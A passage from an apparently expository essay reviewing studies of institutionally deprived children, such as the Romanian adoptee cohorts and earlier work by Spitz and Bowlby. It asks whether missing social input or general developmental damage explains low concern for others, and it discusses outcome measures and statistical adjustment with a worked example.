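# Separating missing social input from general developmental damage in studies of deprived children

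## What deprived children lacked and what is claimed about their values

For more than a century, doctors and psychologists have studied children who spent their first months or years in orphanages, foundling homes and hospital wards. The best-known cases are from Romania, where Nicolae Ceauşescu's government banned abortion and contraception to raise the birth rate, and many parents had children they could not afford to raise. *Designing research to study the effects of institutionalization* (Zeanah, Nelson and colleagues, 2003) puts the number of children in state institutions at the time of the 1989 revolution at over 170,000, most of them in appalling conditions. Families abroad later adopted thousands of these children. Many were small for their age and slow to talk, and some later showed what psychologists call callous-unemotional traits, meaning low guilt, low empathy and little concern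 for others.

The children had gone without social input, which is experience that other people supply, such as responsive care, a stable caregiver, conversation and play. Some of them later cared little about others. These two observations do not establish that a child needs social input to acquire values, because the children had usually gone without much else as well, but the conclusion may still be true. Anyone who wonders whether an AI system could come to care about people without a childhood among them will find the same reasoning appealing.

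### The rival explanations

*Children in Institutional Care*, by van IJzendoorn, Palacios and colleagues, gives two reasons why the cause of a deficit is hard to identify. It is often unclear whether the institution produced the deficit or only maintained one the child arrived with, and the different kinds of deprivation rarely occur separately.

Underfeeding is the most obvious rival explanation. A child short of food grows less, in brain as well as body, and social behaviour may suffer along with everything else. In a pooled analysis of eight studies covering 893 adopted children, longer stays in institutions correlated strongly with shorter stature (0.62). Chronic stress is another possible explanation, though the evidence is more mixed. None of 46 two-year-olds tested in a Romanian institution had the normal daily rise and fall in cortisol, a hormone released under stress, but a smaller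 study of older children in Ukraine found the normal rhythm. A child whose stress system works badly may lash out or withdraw, and a questionnaire could score either as not caring.

Children in institutions also show cognitive delay. Across 75 studies and more than 3,800 children, van IJzendoorn and colleagues report an average IQ or developmental score of 84 for children in institutions and 104 for children in families. A child who cannot tell that a playmate is upset will not comfort the playmate, even if the child would have cared had they understood.

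The remaining rival explanation is that something before admission caused the children's problems. Parents who gave up a child may have been ill, addicted or very poor, and the child may have had a disability from birth. McCall, in *Research, Practice, and Policy Perspectives on Issues of Children*, notes that researchers usually know little or nothing about the birth parents, the pregnancy or the mother's use of alcohol. He adds that birth complications have not consistently predicted adopted children's later school and behaviour problems. This is some evidence against the explanation, although poor records would also prevent a consistent pattern from appearing.

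All of these are forms of general developmental damage, meaning broad harm to growth, health, cognition or stress regulation, which could disturb social behaviour even if values depended on no particular social experience. The explanations do not exclude one another. Wade, Zeanah and colleagues (2019), in *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, followed Romanian children who were randomly assigned to foster care or the usual institutional care. Each additional stressful event that a child reported at age 12 was associated with an increase in aggression, defiance and similar problems at 16 of about 0.18 standard deviations in the usual-care group and 0.02 in the foster-care group. If early neglect does its harm partly by making later stress more damaging, the question of which of the two was responsible may have no answer.

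The word "needs" in the inference may also be too strong. To show that an experience is strictly necessary, researchers would want to study children who had none of it, and no such group exists. Even in a large Bucharest institution, a child might meet 17 different caregivers in a week. These children lacked enough attention from the same few people, so their histories could show at most that a severe shortage of it does harm.

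### Early claims about "affectionless" children

The rival explanations are older than the claim about values. *What Do Babies Need to Thrive?* (Rowold, 2018) traces the term "hospitalism", which doctors in the 1890s used for the high death rate of babies in institutions. Paediatricians in Berlin blamed infection. Arthur Schlossmann, who worked in Dresden and later Düsseldorf, agreed but insisted that babies also needed human milk, and he hired wet nurses. When he arrived in Düsseldorf, 71.5 per cent of infants in the local orphanage were dying; in the infant hospital he founded there, the rate between 1907 and 1912 was 16.8 per cent. Hygiene and food evidently mattered a great deal. But a wet nurse may also hold and talk to the baby she feeds, so the babies could have received nutrition and social input together.

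By the 1930s attention had moved from survival to character. In *Primary Affect Hunger* (1937), the American psychiatrist David Levy described children with an unsatisfied craving for maternal love, which he likened to the need for food in starvation. According to the University of Oregon's *Hospitalism*, a history of the subject, he based the idea on four adopted children, some of them cruelly oblivious to other people's feelings, and wondered whether they had "a deficiency disease of the emotional life". The comparison is a good one, but Levy's evidence could not meet the standard it implies. Doctors establish that a missing vitamin causes a disease by supplying the vitamin and changing nothing else, and nobody had supplied maternal love in that way.

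John Bowlby, the British psychoanalyst who later founded attachment theory, came closer to a test. In 1944 he published case histories of 88 children from a London clinic, half of whom had come there for stealing. He labelled 14 of the thieves "affectionless". Follan and Minnis reexamined the cases in *Forty-four juvenile thieves revisited* and found that 12 of the 14 had had an early, prolonged separation from their main caregiver, compared with 7 of the other 74 children. That difference is too large to be explained by chance. But all 12 had also moved repeatedly between homes or faced other adversity during the separation, such as a long hospital stay without visits. Follan and Minnis suspect that maltreatment before, during or after the separation did more damage than the separation itself, and they think genes also contributed.

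One of Bowlby's cases, a five-year-old called Betty who stole pennies, shows how hard it is to tell the causes apart. She lost her home at seven months and passed through a series of foster homes and a convent school, where adults reportedly treated her harshly. Her mother also described her as difficult from birth. Separation, stress and inborn temperament are all possible explanations. Cognitive delay looks unlikely, since her IQ was average.

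The New York psychologist William Goldfarb improved on this by comparing matched groups. *Effects of Psychological Deprivation in Infancy and Subsequent Stimulation* (Goldfarb, 1945) compared 15 children who had lived in an institution since early infancy with children who had always lived in foster homes. The groups were alike in age, sex, age at entering care and time in care. The institution children's mothers tended to have better jobs than the other group's mothers, so family background is a less convincing explanation of his findings. At about age three, the institution children were behind in intelligence and language, and they were still behind after seven months in foster homes. By then they were as friendly to unfamiliar adults as the other group, but Goldfarb judged them capable of only superficial relationships.

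He also summed up the evidence as pointing to "generalized retardation" in every aspect of personality, which undercuts any narrower claim about values. If everything lagged, the children's shallow relationships may have been part of that general delay. His firmest measurements were of what the children could do, and he inferred how much they cared about anyone from their manner and from inkblot tests.

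René Spitz, a psychoanalyst, made bold claims from a weak comparison. He compared babies in a foundling home with babies in a prison nursery, whose mothers looked after them full time. *Of monkeys and men* (van Rosmalen, van der Horst and van der Veer, 2012) reports that the foundlings often fell ill, their development scores dropped, and about a third had died by a follow-up a few years later. Spitz attributed this to the loss of their mothers. By his own account, though, the foundlings also had hardly any toys, shared one nurse among eight babies, and lay in cots from which they could see only the ceiling. His 1947 film warned that babies without a mother's emotional warmth might grow up "mentally impaired, asocial, criminal, or insane". The oldest survivors in his follow-up were four, so he had no observations of criminality.

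Spitz's best evidence came from the prison nursery. Some babies there were separated from their mothers for up to four months and became weepy, then withdrawn. They recovered fast when their mothers came back. Here, at least, the babies stayed in the same building, so their surroundings were roughly constant. But Spitz recorded grief in infants, which is little evidence of their later concern for others.

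Pinneau (1955), in *The infantile disorders of hospitalism and anaclitic depression*, objected that Spitz had not isolated maternal care from the other differences between his groups. ("Anaclitic depression" was Spitz's name for the babies' grief.) Pinneau also found so many errors and inconsistencies that van Rosmalen and colleagues advise treating all of Spitz's numbers with caution. The criticism came after the conclusion had already spread. Bowlby had consulted Spitz in 1950 and drew on both Spitz and Goldfarb for his report to the World Health Organization. He wrote there that the evidence "leaves no room for doubt" about the grave effects that prolonged deprivation of maternal care may have on character. The report gave the early studies more authority but did not independently test their findings. Duschinsky and colleagues, writing much later and with sympathy for attachment research,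 concede that Bowlby left "separation" and "deprivation" badly underspecified.

### Three levels of institution

In 2001, the American psychologist Megan Gunnar proposed three levels of deprivation, based on what an institution fails to provide. At the first level, children are short of health care, food, stimulation and relationships. Institutions at the second level provide adequate food and health care but leave children without stimulation or relationships. At the third, institutions meet every need except for stable, long-term relationships with caregivers.

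An institution's level limits what a study of its children can show. If children from a first-level institution grow up with little concern for others, any of the rival explanations could be correct, however carefully the outcome is measured. At the second level, the same finding could not easily be due to underfeeding, but the children might have lacked either a particular person or just things to do and people to talk to. Only the third level comes close to isolating the effect of lacking a stable caregiver, and even there the children may have had problems before they arrived.

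Metera, a residential centre for babies in Athens, fits the second level. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues report that the children had adequate food and medical care, but the staff had no time to use the toys with them, and the timetable kept infants in bed for 17.5 hours a day. McCall places the St. Petersburg baby homes in a similar category, which he calls psychosocially depriving. Psychosocial deprivation means a severe shortage of social input and stimulation, whether or not food and medicine are also short.

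Harm found in first-level institutions but absent from second-level ones did not necessarily come from hunger or illness. According to McCall, the institutions that were short of everything also tended to be the worst socially, with 10 to 30 children per caregiver, compared with three to six in institutions whose failings were mainly psychosocial. A difference between the levels may therefore reflect a more severe shortage of social input. Most of the classification also rests on narrative descriptions, since few researchers measured the care that children received. In *A new look at the supposed risks of early institutional rearing*, Woodhouse, Miah and Rutter nonetheless ask whether the risks depend on the pervasive deprivation found in Romania, after finding strikingly different outcomes in studies from Romania, Greece and Hong Kong/China.

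### The two Romanian cohorts

Much of the best evidence comes from two groups of children. The English and Romanian Adoptees study (ERA) followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania after the revolution. Of these, 144 came from institutions, which at the time clearly belonged to Gunnar's first level. The comparison group was 52 children adopted within Britain before the age of six months, none of whom had suffered severe deprivation. Comparing adoptees with other adoptees controls for adoption itself and for the rather advantaged homes that adoptive parents provide, but not for differences in ancestry, pregnancy or birth.

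For that reason the more informative comparison is often among the Romanian children themselves, whose deprivation lasted from a few weeks to about three and a half years. Zeanah and colleagues cite a finding that six-year-olds who were indiscriminately friendly with strangers had spent an average of 22 months in deprivation, twice as long as children with no signs of attachment disorder. The ERA researchers came to divide the group at six months. Children who left earlier resembled the British adoptees on most measures, and lasting problems were concentrated among those who left later. The threshold is probably not fixed by human development, since McCall puts the age before which adoption seems to prevent lasting effects anywhere from 6 to 24 months, depending partly on how bad the institution was. Because most of the children had entered institutions soon after birth, those who stayed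 longer were also older when they left, so length of deprivation and age at rescue are hard to separate.

Another weakness of adoptee studies is that somebody chose which children to adopt. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project (BEIP), begun in 2001, avoided this problem by assigning children at random. Its researchers screened 187 children in the city's six institutions for young children and excluded 51 on medical grounds, mainly genetic syndromes, signs of fetal alcohol syndrome and abnormal head size. They then drew names from a hat to assign the remaining 136, aged 6 to 31 months, to new foster families or to care as usual. Another 72 Bucharest children who had always lived with their own families served as a comparison group.

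The exclusions address the rival explanation that disabilities were present before admission. More than one child in four had a condition serious enough to compromise development, and without the screening, the researchers would have counted the effects of those conditions as effects of the institution. However, because children in institutions lag in head growth, the rule about head size may have excluded some whom the institution had harmed most.

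Screening did not make the institutional children equivalent to the family-reared ones. Their average birth weight was 2,767 grams, against 3,338 in the comparison group, a difference that existed before they entered an institution. The two randomized groups did not differ in birth weight, age or share of life spent in institutions, so comparing them avoids this problem.

The institutions had also changed since the ERA children left. By 2001 foreign aid had equipped most of them with toys and playgrounds, though caregivers mostly watched the children play and rarely spoke while feeding several of them in turn, a bite at a time. That is closer to Gunnar's second level than to her first. Even so, moving to a foster family changes many things in a child's life at once. In *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project*, which pools nearly 20 years of assessments,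 the foster-care group had fewer symptoms of attachment disorder, but also higher IQs and larger bodies. Randomization can show that moving to a family caused a benefit, but not which part of family life the children had been missing.

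## Choosing outcomes that measure values and not ability

A randomized trial can show that foster care raised or lowered a score without showing what the score measures. Suppose a four-year-old in an institution sees another child fall and cry, and carries on playing. The four-year-old may not care, may not have noticed the crying, or may have thought the other child was pretending. They may also have wanted to help but been unable to put down a new toy, or they may avoid upset children because the last one hit them. Only the first explanation concerns the child's values, but an observer using a checklist would record all five the same way.

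Researchers therefore have to choose an outcome before they can argue about causes. If a measure mixes concern for others with language or attention, even a perfect experiment cannot show which of them deprivation damaged. Testing the claim about values requires a value-relevant outcome, which measures what a person cares about or will give something up for, rather than what they can do. Researchers have no pure measure of this kind, and each one they use leaves different alternative explanations possible.

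| Measure | What it records | What else could explain a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Observed helping | Whether a child helps someone in a staged situation | Not noticing or not understanding the need; wariness of the adult |
| Callous-unemotional questionnaire | A general impression from a parent, a teacher or the young person | Any of the alternatives, and the informant's own bias |
| Disinhibited social engagement | Overfamiliar behaviour with strangers | Weak impulse control; the behaviour says little about caring |
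| Moral judgment task | Ratings of harmful acts in stories or pictures | Misreading intentions, which a good task can detect |
| Dictator game | How much a child gives away with no chance of return | Misunderstanding the rules; weak impulse control |
| Trust game | How much a child stakes on a partner who may give more back | Distrust of the partner; dislike of risk |

### Observed helping

Watching children help seems the most direct approach. In *Better Language — Faster Helper*, Kochukhova, Dyagileva and colleagues (2021) tested 49 toddlers in an institution in Simferopol, Crimea, and 49 family-reared toddlers of the same age and sex. An experimenter stirred a cup of tea on top of a box, dropped the spoon through a narrow hole, and tried and failed to reach it. The child could see the spoon and easily take it out through the open side of the box. If the child did nothing for about 13 seconds,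 the experimenter looked at them and said she had dropped the spoon. Ten of the institution children never returned it, compared with two of the family-reared children.

The researchers also tested the toddlers' language and general cognition. Within the institution group, the children who did not help were about as advanced in cognition as those who did, but clearly behind them in language. When the analysis included both language and where the child lived, only language predicted helping. Time spent in the institution made no difference. Without the language tests, the result would have suggested that institutions make children less helpful.

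Kochukhova and colleagues suggest that children with little language had trouble following a scene that the experimenter set up partly in words. The study had only 12 non-helpers in total, so it could easily have missed a smaller separate effect of the institution. The institution may also have delayed the children's language. Still, nothing in the results suggests that the ten children cared less about the experimenter. A toddler gives up almost nothing by handing back a spoon, so even the children who did it revealed little about what they would give up for someone else.

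Making children give up a reward to be generous can help, and higher stakes are not the only reason. *Preschool Children Fail Primate Prosocial Game Because of Attentional Task Demands* describes 31 children who played two versions of a game, choosing between two trays, one of which delivered a reward to a partner. In the first version, the child received a reward too. Children pulled the generous tray only 7 percentage points more often when a partner was present than when the partner's place was empty, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second version, the generous tray left the child with nothing, and the difference rose to 30 points. The study attributes the children's failure in the first version to the attention that the game demands. Since attention problems are common after institutional care, a researcher who gave deprived children only that version could easily mistake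 inattention for selfishness.

### Questionnaires about callousness

Most of the evidence on deprived children's concern for others comes from questionnaires, usually the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits. It has 24 items, each scored from 0 to 3, with versions for parents, teachers and young people. It covers callousness, being "uncaring" and being unemotional. Some items are about whether the person shows their feelings or cares about doing well at school. A withdrawn or inattentive teenager could score badly on those items while caring a lot about other people.

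In *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023) searched for every study that had measured these traits, or psychopathic traits more broadly, in people who had lived in foster, residential or institutional care, and found 22. Their scoping review maps the evidence without grading its quality, and five of the 22 studies drew on a single sample, ERA.

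Scores were usually higher than normal. Five studies gave the inventory to children or adolescents, and in three of them the average score was above a suggested cut-off. In the other two it was below the cut-off but still considerably higher than in a community sample. In a Spanish study that used a different questionnaire, the average boy in foster care scored above the 80th percentile and the average girl above the 85th.

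The result often depended on who filled in the form. In the ERA study, parents' ratings of the adolescents exceeded the cut-off, but the adolescents' own ratings did not. In an American foster-care sample, caregivers who rated a teenager as callous also tended to report aggression and rule-breaking, but the teenagers' own callousness scores were unrelated to those reports. A caregiver who finds a child difficult may rate the child poorly on every form, but a callous teenager may see nothing wrong with how they treat people, so the disagreement does not show which informant is right.

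Only two of the studies, the Spanish study and the ERA study, tested whether callous-unemotional traits increased with time in care, and neither found an association. If a lack of social input caused the traits, one would expect longer deprivation to produce more of them, so these results count against that claim, but less than they appear to. For the foster children in the Spanish study, a longer stay meant more time in a family, which is hardly more deprivation.

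For *Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*, Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012) posted the inventory to the ERA families shortly after the assessment at age 15. Parents' and adolescents' scores correlated only moderately, at 0.57. The researchers then compared roughly the top fifth of scorers with everyone else. The two groups did not differ significantly in time spent in an institution, but the p-value was 0.08 and there were few high scorers, so this is weak evidence that there was no difference.

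The high scorers also had a lower average IQ (88.7, against 98.2 for the rest), and more of them had attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), so parents may have seen slow or inattentive teenagers as uncaring. But parents do not seem to have been relabelling delinquency. Of 22 adolescents whom parents rated above the cut-off and who had a psychiatric assessment, 19 did not have conduct disorder, the diagnosis for persistent aggression and serious rule-breaking. Kumsta and colleagues mention that about 75 per cent of high scorers in a large British survey also had no conduct disorder, so high scores without the disorder are not limited to deprived children.

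Pasalich and colleagues point out that nearly all of the 22 studies also lacked a measure of the traits from before the children entered care, and many of the children had already been maltreated by then. The Bucharest trial avoids this problem by randomizing. It found that fewer children had very high scores after foster care, but the average score did not differ.

### Friendliness towards strangers

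Disinhibited social engagement means approaching and going off with strangers without the usual caution. Older studies call it disinhibited attachment or indiscriminate friendliness. Few outcomes have a clearer link to institutional deprivation. *Adult disinhibited social engagement in adoptees exposed to extreme institutional deprivation* (Kennedy, Kreppner and colleagues, 2017) reported on the ERA adoptees at about age 23. Disinhibited social engagement was about six times as common among those who had spent more than six months in institutions as among those who had spent less. A later ERA paper, *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* (2025), still treats it as a specific consequence of early institutional care.

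Overfamiliarity with strangers is not a measure of values, even though it is strongly linked to deprivation. Someone who hugs a stranger or asks an intrusive question is not showing indifference to that person. Gorter, Helder and colleagues followed internationally adopted children and tested two competing explanations of this behaviour, difficulty with attachment and generally weak impulse control. Neither amounts to a lack of concern. By young adulthood the behaviour seemed fairly harmless. The ERA adoptees who showed it were as satisfied with their lives as the others and felt as secure with their adoptive parents, and some had found work in sales, where being open with strangers was useful.

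Kennedy and colleagues did, however, find a connection between disinhibited engagement and callous-unemotional traits. Parents' ratings of these traits averaged 19.6 in a low-deprivation group, made up of the British adoptees and the Romanians who had left institutions before six months. Among adoptees with longer deprivation, those without disinhibited engagement averaged 21.4, hardly different from the low-deprivation group, and those with it averaged 32.8.

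The raised scores therefore came almost entirely from the 21 adoptees, out of the 72 with longer deprivation, who showed disinhibited engagement. The other 51 had also spent between 6 and 43 months in Ceauşescu's institutions, yet their parents rated them, on average, about as caring as people who had suffered little or no deprivation. This is evidence against a simple rule that children who miss early care will not come to care about others.

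The 21 also had more symptoms of ADHD and autism than the 51, and two-thirds of them were unemployed, compared with under a quarter of the 51. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that callous-unemotional traits may be part of a wider deprivation syndrome. General developmental damage would produce a cluster of difficulties like this, but an especially severe shortage of care might too. Parents supplied both the callousness ratings and the descriptions interviewers used to judge disinhibition, which may have inflated the connection between the two.

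A small clinical study in Pasalich and colleagues' review suggests that disinhibition itself is not linked to callousness. The study covered 20 children with attachment problems. All 15 who also had reactive attachment disorder, in which a child seldom seeks or responds to comfort, showed callous-unemotional traits, while none of the five with disinhibited engagement alone did. Five children are too few to settle the matter, but the result fits the view that being too friendly and being uncaring are separate problems that sometimes occur together.

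### Judging accidents

A moral judgment task can separate concern about harm from the ability to read intentions if its stories vary intent and harm independently. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* (Baez, Herrera and colleagues, 2018) reports on such a task, given in Cali, Colombia, to 35 boys aged 12 to 19 from an institution and 22 boys of similar age and education who lived with their families. In each story, a character either did or did not intend harm, and either did or did not cause it. The boys rated each act from totally forbidden to totally permissible.

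The two groups rated deliberate harm, failed attempts at harm and harmless acts similarly. They differed only on accidents, which the institutionalized boys condemned more severely. The institutionalized boys rated accidental harm as worse than attempted harm, while the other boys did the opposite. In a second task, which used short picture sequences, the institutionalized boys more often mistook accidents for deliberate acts and wanted more punishment for them.

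Baez and colleagues also tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. The boys looked at 17 photographs of eyes and chose a word for what each person was thinking or feeling. The institutionalized boys averaged 7.8 correct and the others 10.1, and boys with lower scores judged accidents more harshly. The eyes test is a debatable measure of theory of mind, because some psychologists think it measures recognition of emotion more than reasoning about beliefs, but both of these are abilities.

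None of this is evidence that the Cali boys lacked moral concern. A boy who did not mind people getting hurt would have no reason to judge accidents especially severely. Earlier research, which Baez and colleagues cite, linked psychopathy to judging accidents more leniently, so the Cali boys erred in the opposite direction. They were also as likely as the other boys to say that they felt sorry for the victims. They seem instead to have lacked a readiness to let an innocent intention excuse a bad outcome, which ordinary children acquire gradually between about 5 and 11.

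But the study cannot show that the boys' concern was intact. Saying that one feels sorry requires no sacrifice, and the two groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also excluded anyone with a history of psychiatric or behavioural disorders, which may have removed the most callous boys. Most important for any claim about early experience, the boys had entered the institution at an average age of ten and a half, and none had entered before the age of three.

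### Games with something to lose

Economic games come closest to measuring values because the player gives up something real. In the dictator game, a child receives some coins or stickers and may give any number of them to someone else. *Young dictators* explains that the game is appealing because the giver always loses what they share, the recipient cannot return the favour, and the experimenter can keep the choice anonymous. A child who distrusts other people has nothing to fear from the game. The child must still understand the rules. In *Parental reflective functioning and internalizing symptoms predict altruistic prosocial behaviour in children* (2025), researchers checked this with three questions before each child divided six coins.

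*Family Income Affects Children's Altruistic Behavior in the Dictator Game* (Chen, Zhu and Chen, 2013) reports how 469 four-year-olds in rural China shared stickers in the game. Many of their parents had left to work in cities. Children with absent parents gave away as many stickers as the others, and children from poorer families gave more than those from richer ones. This counts against the idea that any early separation reduces generosity. But such children usually live with grandparents or other relatives, so most had probably not gone without care.

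The best-controlled game with children from institutions measures trust instead. *To trust or not to trust* (Pitula et al., 2017) compared 53 young people adopted from institutions abroad, at about age one on average, with 33 who had always lived with their own families. The participants were about 13 on average. On each turn, the player decided whether to share coins with a different anonymous peer, who might send back a larger number or keep them all. The participants also played a computerized lottery with the same choices and odds.

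The lottery lets researchers distinguish a reluctance to rely on people from a general dislike of risk. The family-reared group tended to share more with peers than they put into the lottery, and they kept sharing after peers had let them down. The adoptees invested more in the lottery than in peers, especially if they had been over a year old at adoption. They also adjusted quickly to how the peers behaved. Pitula and colleagues conclude that the adoptees were more mistrustful and possibly more accurate in deciding whom to trust.

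A player who expects to get nothing back has a good reason to keep the coins, so the lower sharing does not show that the adoptees were selfish. The game does not completely rule out selfishness, though, because a more generous player would also favour peers over a lottery that benefits nobody else. The researchers could have separated the two explanations if the same adoptees had also played a dictator game, in which expectations of repayment do not matter. Mistrust is still the more natural reading, because the adoptees were sensitive to good treatment as well as bad.

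Results from other trust studies are less consistent. *Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust* followed 570 people aged 14 to 25 for about a year and a half. Trust normally grew over these years, but less in those who reported a difficult family life. In a computational model, a fall in aversion to social risk best explained the normal growth, and this aversion has little to do with how much the players valued their partners. In *The Effect of Social Exclusion on Trust Among Youth Orphaned by HIV/AIDS*, however, orphans trusted their partners in 64 to 76 per cent of decisions, compared with 56 to 58 per cent for other young people. Losing a parent to illness differs from spending infancy in an institution, and neither study measured concern for others.

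In the most thorough recent study, *Empathy and mentalization as mediators between childhood maltreatment and social decision-making*, Benoit, Maheux and colleagues (2026) recruited 327 adults online, asked them about childhood abuse and neglect, and had them play seven games. People who reported more maltreatment were no less cooperative overall, gave no less in the dictator game, and contributed slightly more to a shared pot. But they behaved worse in two decisions. They were more likely to take points from another player while a third player, who could punish them, was watching, and they spent more of their own points punishing partners who had cooperated.

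Those two decisions look like genuine signs of lower concern, and emotional empathy statistically mediated the associations. For taking points, the mediator was how far people shared others' feelings, and for punishing cooperators it was how much they enjoyed others' distress. The ability to understand other people's minds added nothing once the analysis included these. But the researchers measured everything in one session, and careless answers could produce a similar pattern. Someone who clicks at random will report more abuse, more pleasure in others' pain and more spiteful punishment than most honest respondents, whose answers to such questions tend to be low. Benoit and colleagues removed people who failed attention checks, but 65 participants never received them.

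Few studies of people with early adversity have used choices that require giving something up. *Early life adversity shapes neural and behavioural responses to oxytocin* (2026) notes in its introduction that researchers have paid less attention to outcomes such as altruistic donations than to emotional and behavioural problems. Studies of children from institutions still rely mostly on the callousness questionnaire.

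### Survivors who trace their helping to their suffering

Some people with terrible childhoods devote much of their lives to helping others. *Childhood predictors of charitable giving and helping across 22 countries* (2025) reviews studies that link childhood adversity to less helping in adulthood, others that link it to more empathy, and others that find no association. The results may differ partly because researchers define adversity differently.

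Rohner, Salas Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *Childhood adversity and later life prosocial behavior*, interviewed 29 Irish adults aged 50 to 77 about childhood adversity, how they had dealt with it, and its good and bad effects. Seventeen had lived in institutions as children, and 12 had suffered abuse or neglect within their families. The researchers searched the transcripts for links between these experiences and helping other people. Nearly all of the institutional survivors reported emotional neglect, physical neglect and physical abuse. People in both groups spoke of heightened empathy, of helping as part of who they were, and of wanting to make things better for others. The institutional survivors also condemned the social values that had allowed their treatment. Some of those mistreated by their families described exhaustion from caring too much.

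Interviews of this kind can reveal motives that no questionnaire covers. A person who says they help because they remember being helpless is describing a value and a reason for it, which is more than a callousness score provides. Some people who suffered severe neglect in childhood also describe a strong concern for others in these interviews, which is evidence against the claim that such neglect always prevents concern.

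They cannot show how common this is, or that the suffering caused the helping. Rohner and colleagues recruited through advertisements, radio programmes, word of mouth and survivors' groups, and people who feel no concern for others are unlikely to volunteer for a long interview about a painful past. The researchers also analysed the interviews with reference to a theory called "altruism born of suffering", which made that pattern easier to find. Nobody observed the helping, and after half a century people may see a pattern in their lives that was not there at the time. The survivors also may not have missed out on early care. Anyone who had lived in an Irish institution at some time in childhood or adolescence could take part as an institutional survivor, and someone who arrived at eight could have had a devoted parent until then.

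## Deciding what to adjust for, with a worked example

After choosing an outcome, researchers have to decide which differences between deprived children and other children to adjust for. Adjusting for IQ, for example, means comparing deprived children with other children of the same IQ, either by matching them or by including IQ in a regression. An adjustment can remove part of the effect that the researchers want to measure, or create a difference unrelated to it. Adjusting for everything available can therefore mislead, even though a lack of social input may seem the only explanation left if deprived children still show less concern for others once weight, health and IQ are equal. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, cite a review of observational studies of multiple risk factors in which about seven in ten studies adjusted every factor for all the others,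 a method prone to these errors.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

The total effect of deprivation on a values score is the difference between the score a child gets after deprivation and the score the same child would have got without it. This includes every route by which deprivation acts, while the direct effect leaves out a specified route. For example, neglect may slow a child's cognitive development, which may make the child less responsive to other people. The direct effect that leaves out this route is everything else neglect does to the child's values. It is more useful than the total effect for separating missing social input from cognitive delay, so researchers have a good reason to want to hold IQ constant.

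Epidemiologists decide what to adjust for by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A simple diagram for deprivation and values has these connections:

- Deprivation affects values directly.
- Deprivation lowers IQ, and IQ affects values.
- Underfeeding often accompanies deprivation, and it also lowers IQ.
- Prenatal harm, such as a mother's heavy drinking, lowers IQ and also affects values directly.

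Underfeeding is a confounder here because it is associated with deprivation and also affects the outcome. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) illustrates confounding with a simplified example about alcohol and tuberculosis. If overcrowded housing leads people to drink and also spreads tuberculosis, drinkers will have more tuberculosis even if alcohol doesn't cause it. Comparing people in equally crowded housing removes the false association.

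IQ is a mediator in this diagram because deprivation has part of its effect through it, and adjusting for IQ removes that part. IQ is also a collider, a variable that two others both affect, in this case deprivation and prenatal harm. This is a problem only if researchers compare children of equal IQ, which creates an association between the two causes. A child from an ordinary family who scores as low as a neglected child probably has some other reason for the low score, and prenatal harm is one candidate.

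The diagram assumes that deprivation lowers IQ, but some children may have had a low IQ before they were deprived. Suppose that an institution does its children no harm, but half of them, and a tenth of other children, have a disability from birth that lowers IQ by 20 points. Suppose also that each point of IQ raises a values score by 0.2 points. The institution's children will then average 8 points lower in IQ and 1.6 points lower in values than other children. IQ is a confounder in this case, and adjusting for it correctly reduces the difference in values to zero. If instead none of the children has a disability and neglect lowers IQ by 8 points, the averages are the same, but the 1.6 points are an effect of neglect and the same adjustment wrongly removes them. Researchers therefore need evidence beyond these averages about why the children's IQ was low in order to choose the right analysis.

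The same measurement can be safe to adjust for in one analysis and unsafe in another. *A Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Foster Care and Institutional Care for Children*, a paper from the Bucharest trial, reports that children with lower cognitive scores at the start had more signs of disinhibited attachment disorder afterwards, whichever group they were in. The researchers measured cognition before assigning anyone to foster care, so foster care cannot have influenced the scores, and adjusting for them is harmless when estimating its effect. But the children had already lived in institutions for months by then, so the same scores could be a mediator in an estimate of the harm that institutions do. The ERA researchers faced a similar choice over weight and head growth, since a small head may reflect hunger, neglect or a problem from before birth.

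In *Why IQ is not a covariate in cognitive studies of neurodevelopmental disorders* (2009), Dennis, Francis and colleagues argue that researchers who study children with developmental disorders should seldom adjust for IQ. They point out that nobody who studies brain injury in adults adjusts for IQ measured after the injury, because the injury may have lowered it. A child with a disorder from birth has no earlier, unaffected IQ to use instead. Much the same is true of a child who entered an institution as a newborn.

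Dennis and colleagues also object that matching on IQ produces unrepresentative groups. Matching at an IQ midway between the institution and family averages compares institution children who have done better than most with family children who have done worse than most. They describe a simulation in which adjusting for education made alcoholics appear to perform better than non-alcoholics. But they accept adjusting for IQ when it is a mediator and the researcher wants the direct effect, provided the researcher can defend a causal account of how the variables are related.

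The choice of what to adjust for can change a study's findings. *Quantifying the resolution of spatial and temporal representation in children* compared typically developing children with children who had one of two chromosomal conditions, and ran the analysis with and without IQ. With IQ included, no predictor was significant on the tests of timing. On a spatial test, a difference between the typically developing children and one of the other groups appeared only when IQ was included.

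### A worked example

An invented example with known causes shows how far each adjustment can be from the truth. Let S be 1 for children who suffered psychosocial deprivation and 0 for the rest. N is 1 for children who were underfed, which applies to 80 per cent of the deprived children and 10 per cent of the others. U is a prenatal harm that nobody has measured. It has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it is unrelated to S and N. Two equations produce each child's IQ and values score, V:

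IQ = 100 − 10S − 8N − 9U + noise (standard deviation 12)

V = 50 − 4S + 0.2(IQ − 100) − 5U

The direct effect of deprivation on values is therefore −4. Deprivation also lowers IQ by 10 points, which reduces V by another 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, so the total effect is −6.

A researcher who adjusts for nothing will find a larger difference. Deprivation lowers the deprived group's IQ by 10 points, and the group's higher rate of underfeeding lowers it by a further 8 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 5.6 points. This IQ gap of 15.6 points lowers V by 3.1 points, and the direct effect lowers it by another 4, giving a difference of −7.1. Prenatal harm contributes nothing because it is equally common in both groups.

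Adjusting for underfeeding means comparing well-fed deprived children with other well-fed children, and underfed deprived children with other underfed children. The IQ gap shrinks to 10 points and the difference in V to −4 − 2 = −6, which is the total effect. If the question were instead how much harm was done by an institution that both neglected and underfed its children, underfeeding would be part of the exposure, and −7.1 would be correct.

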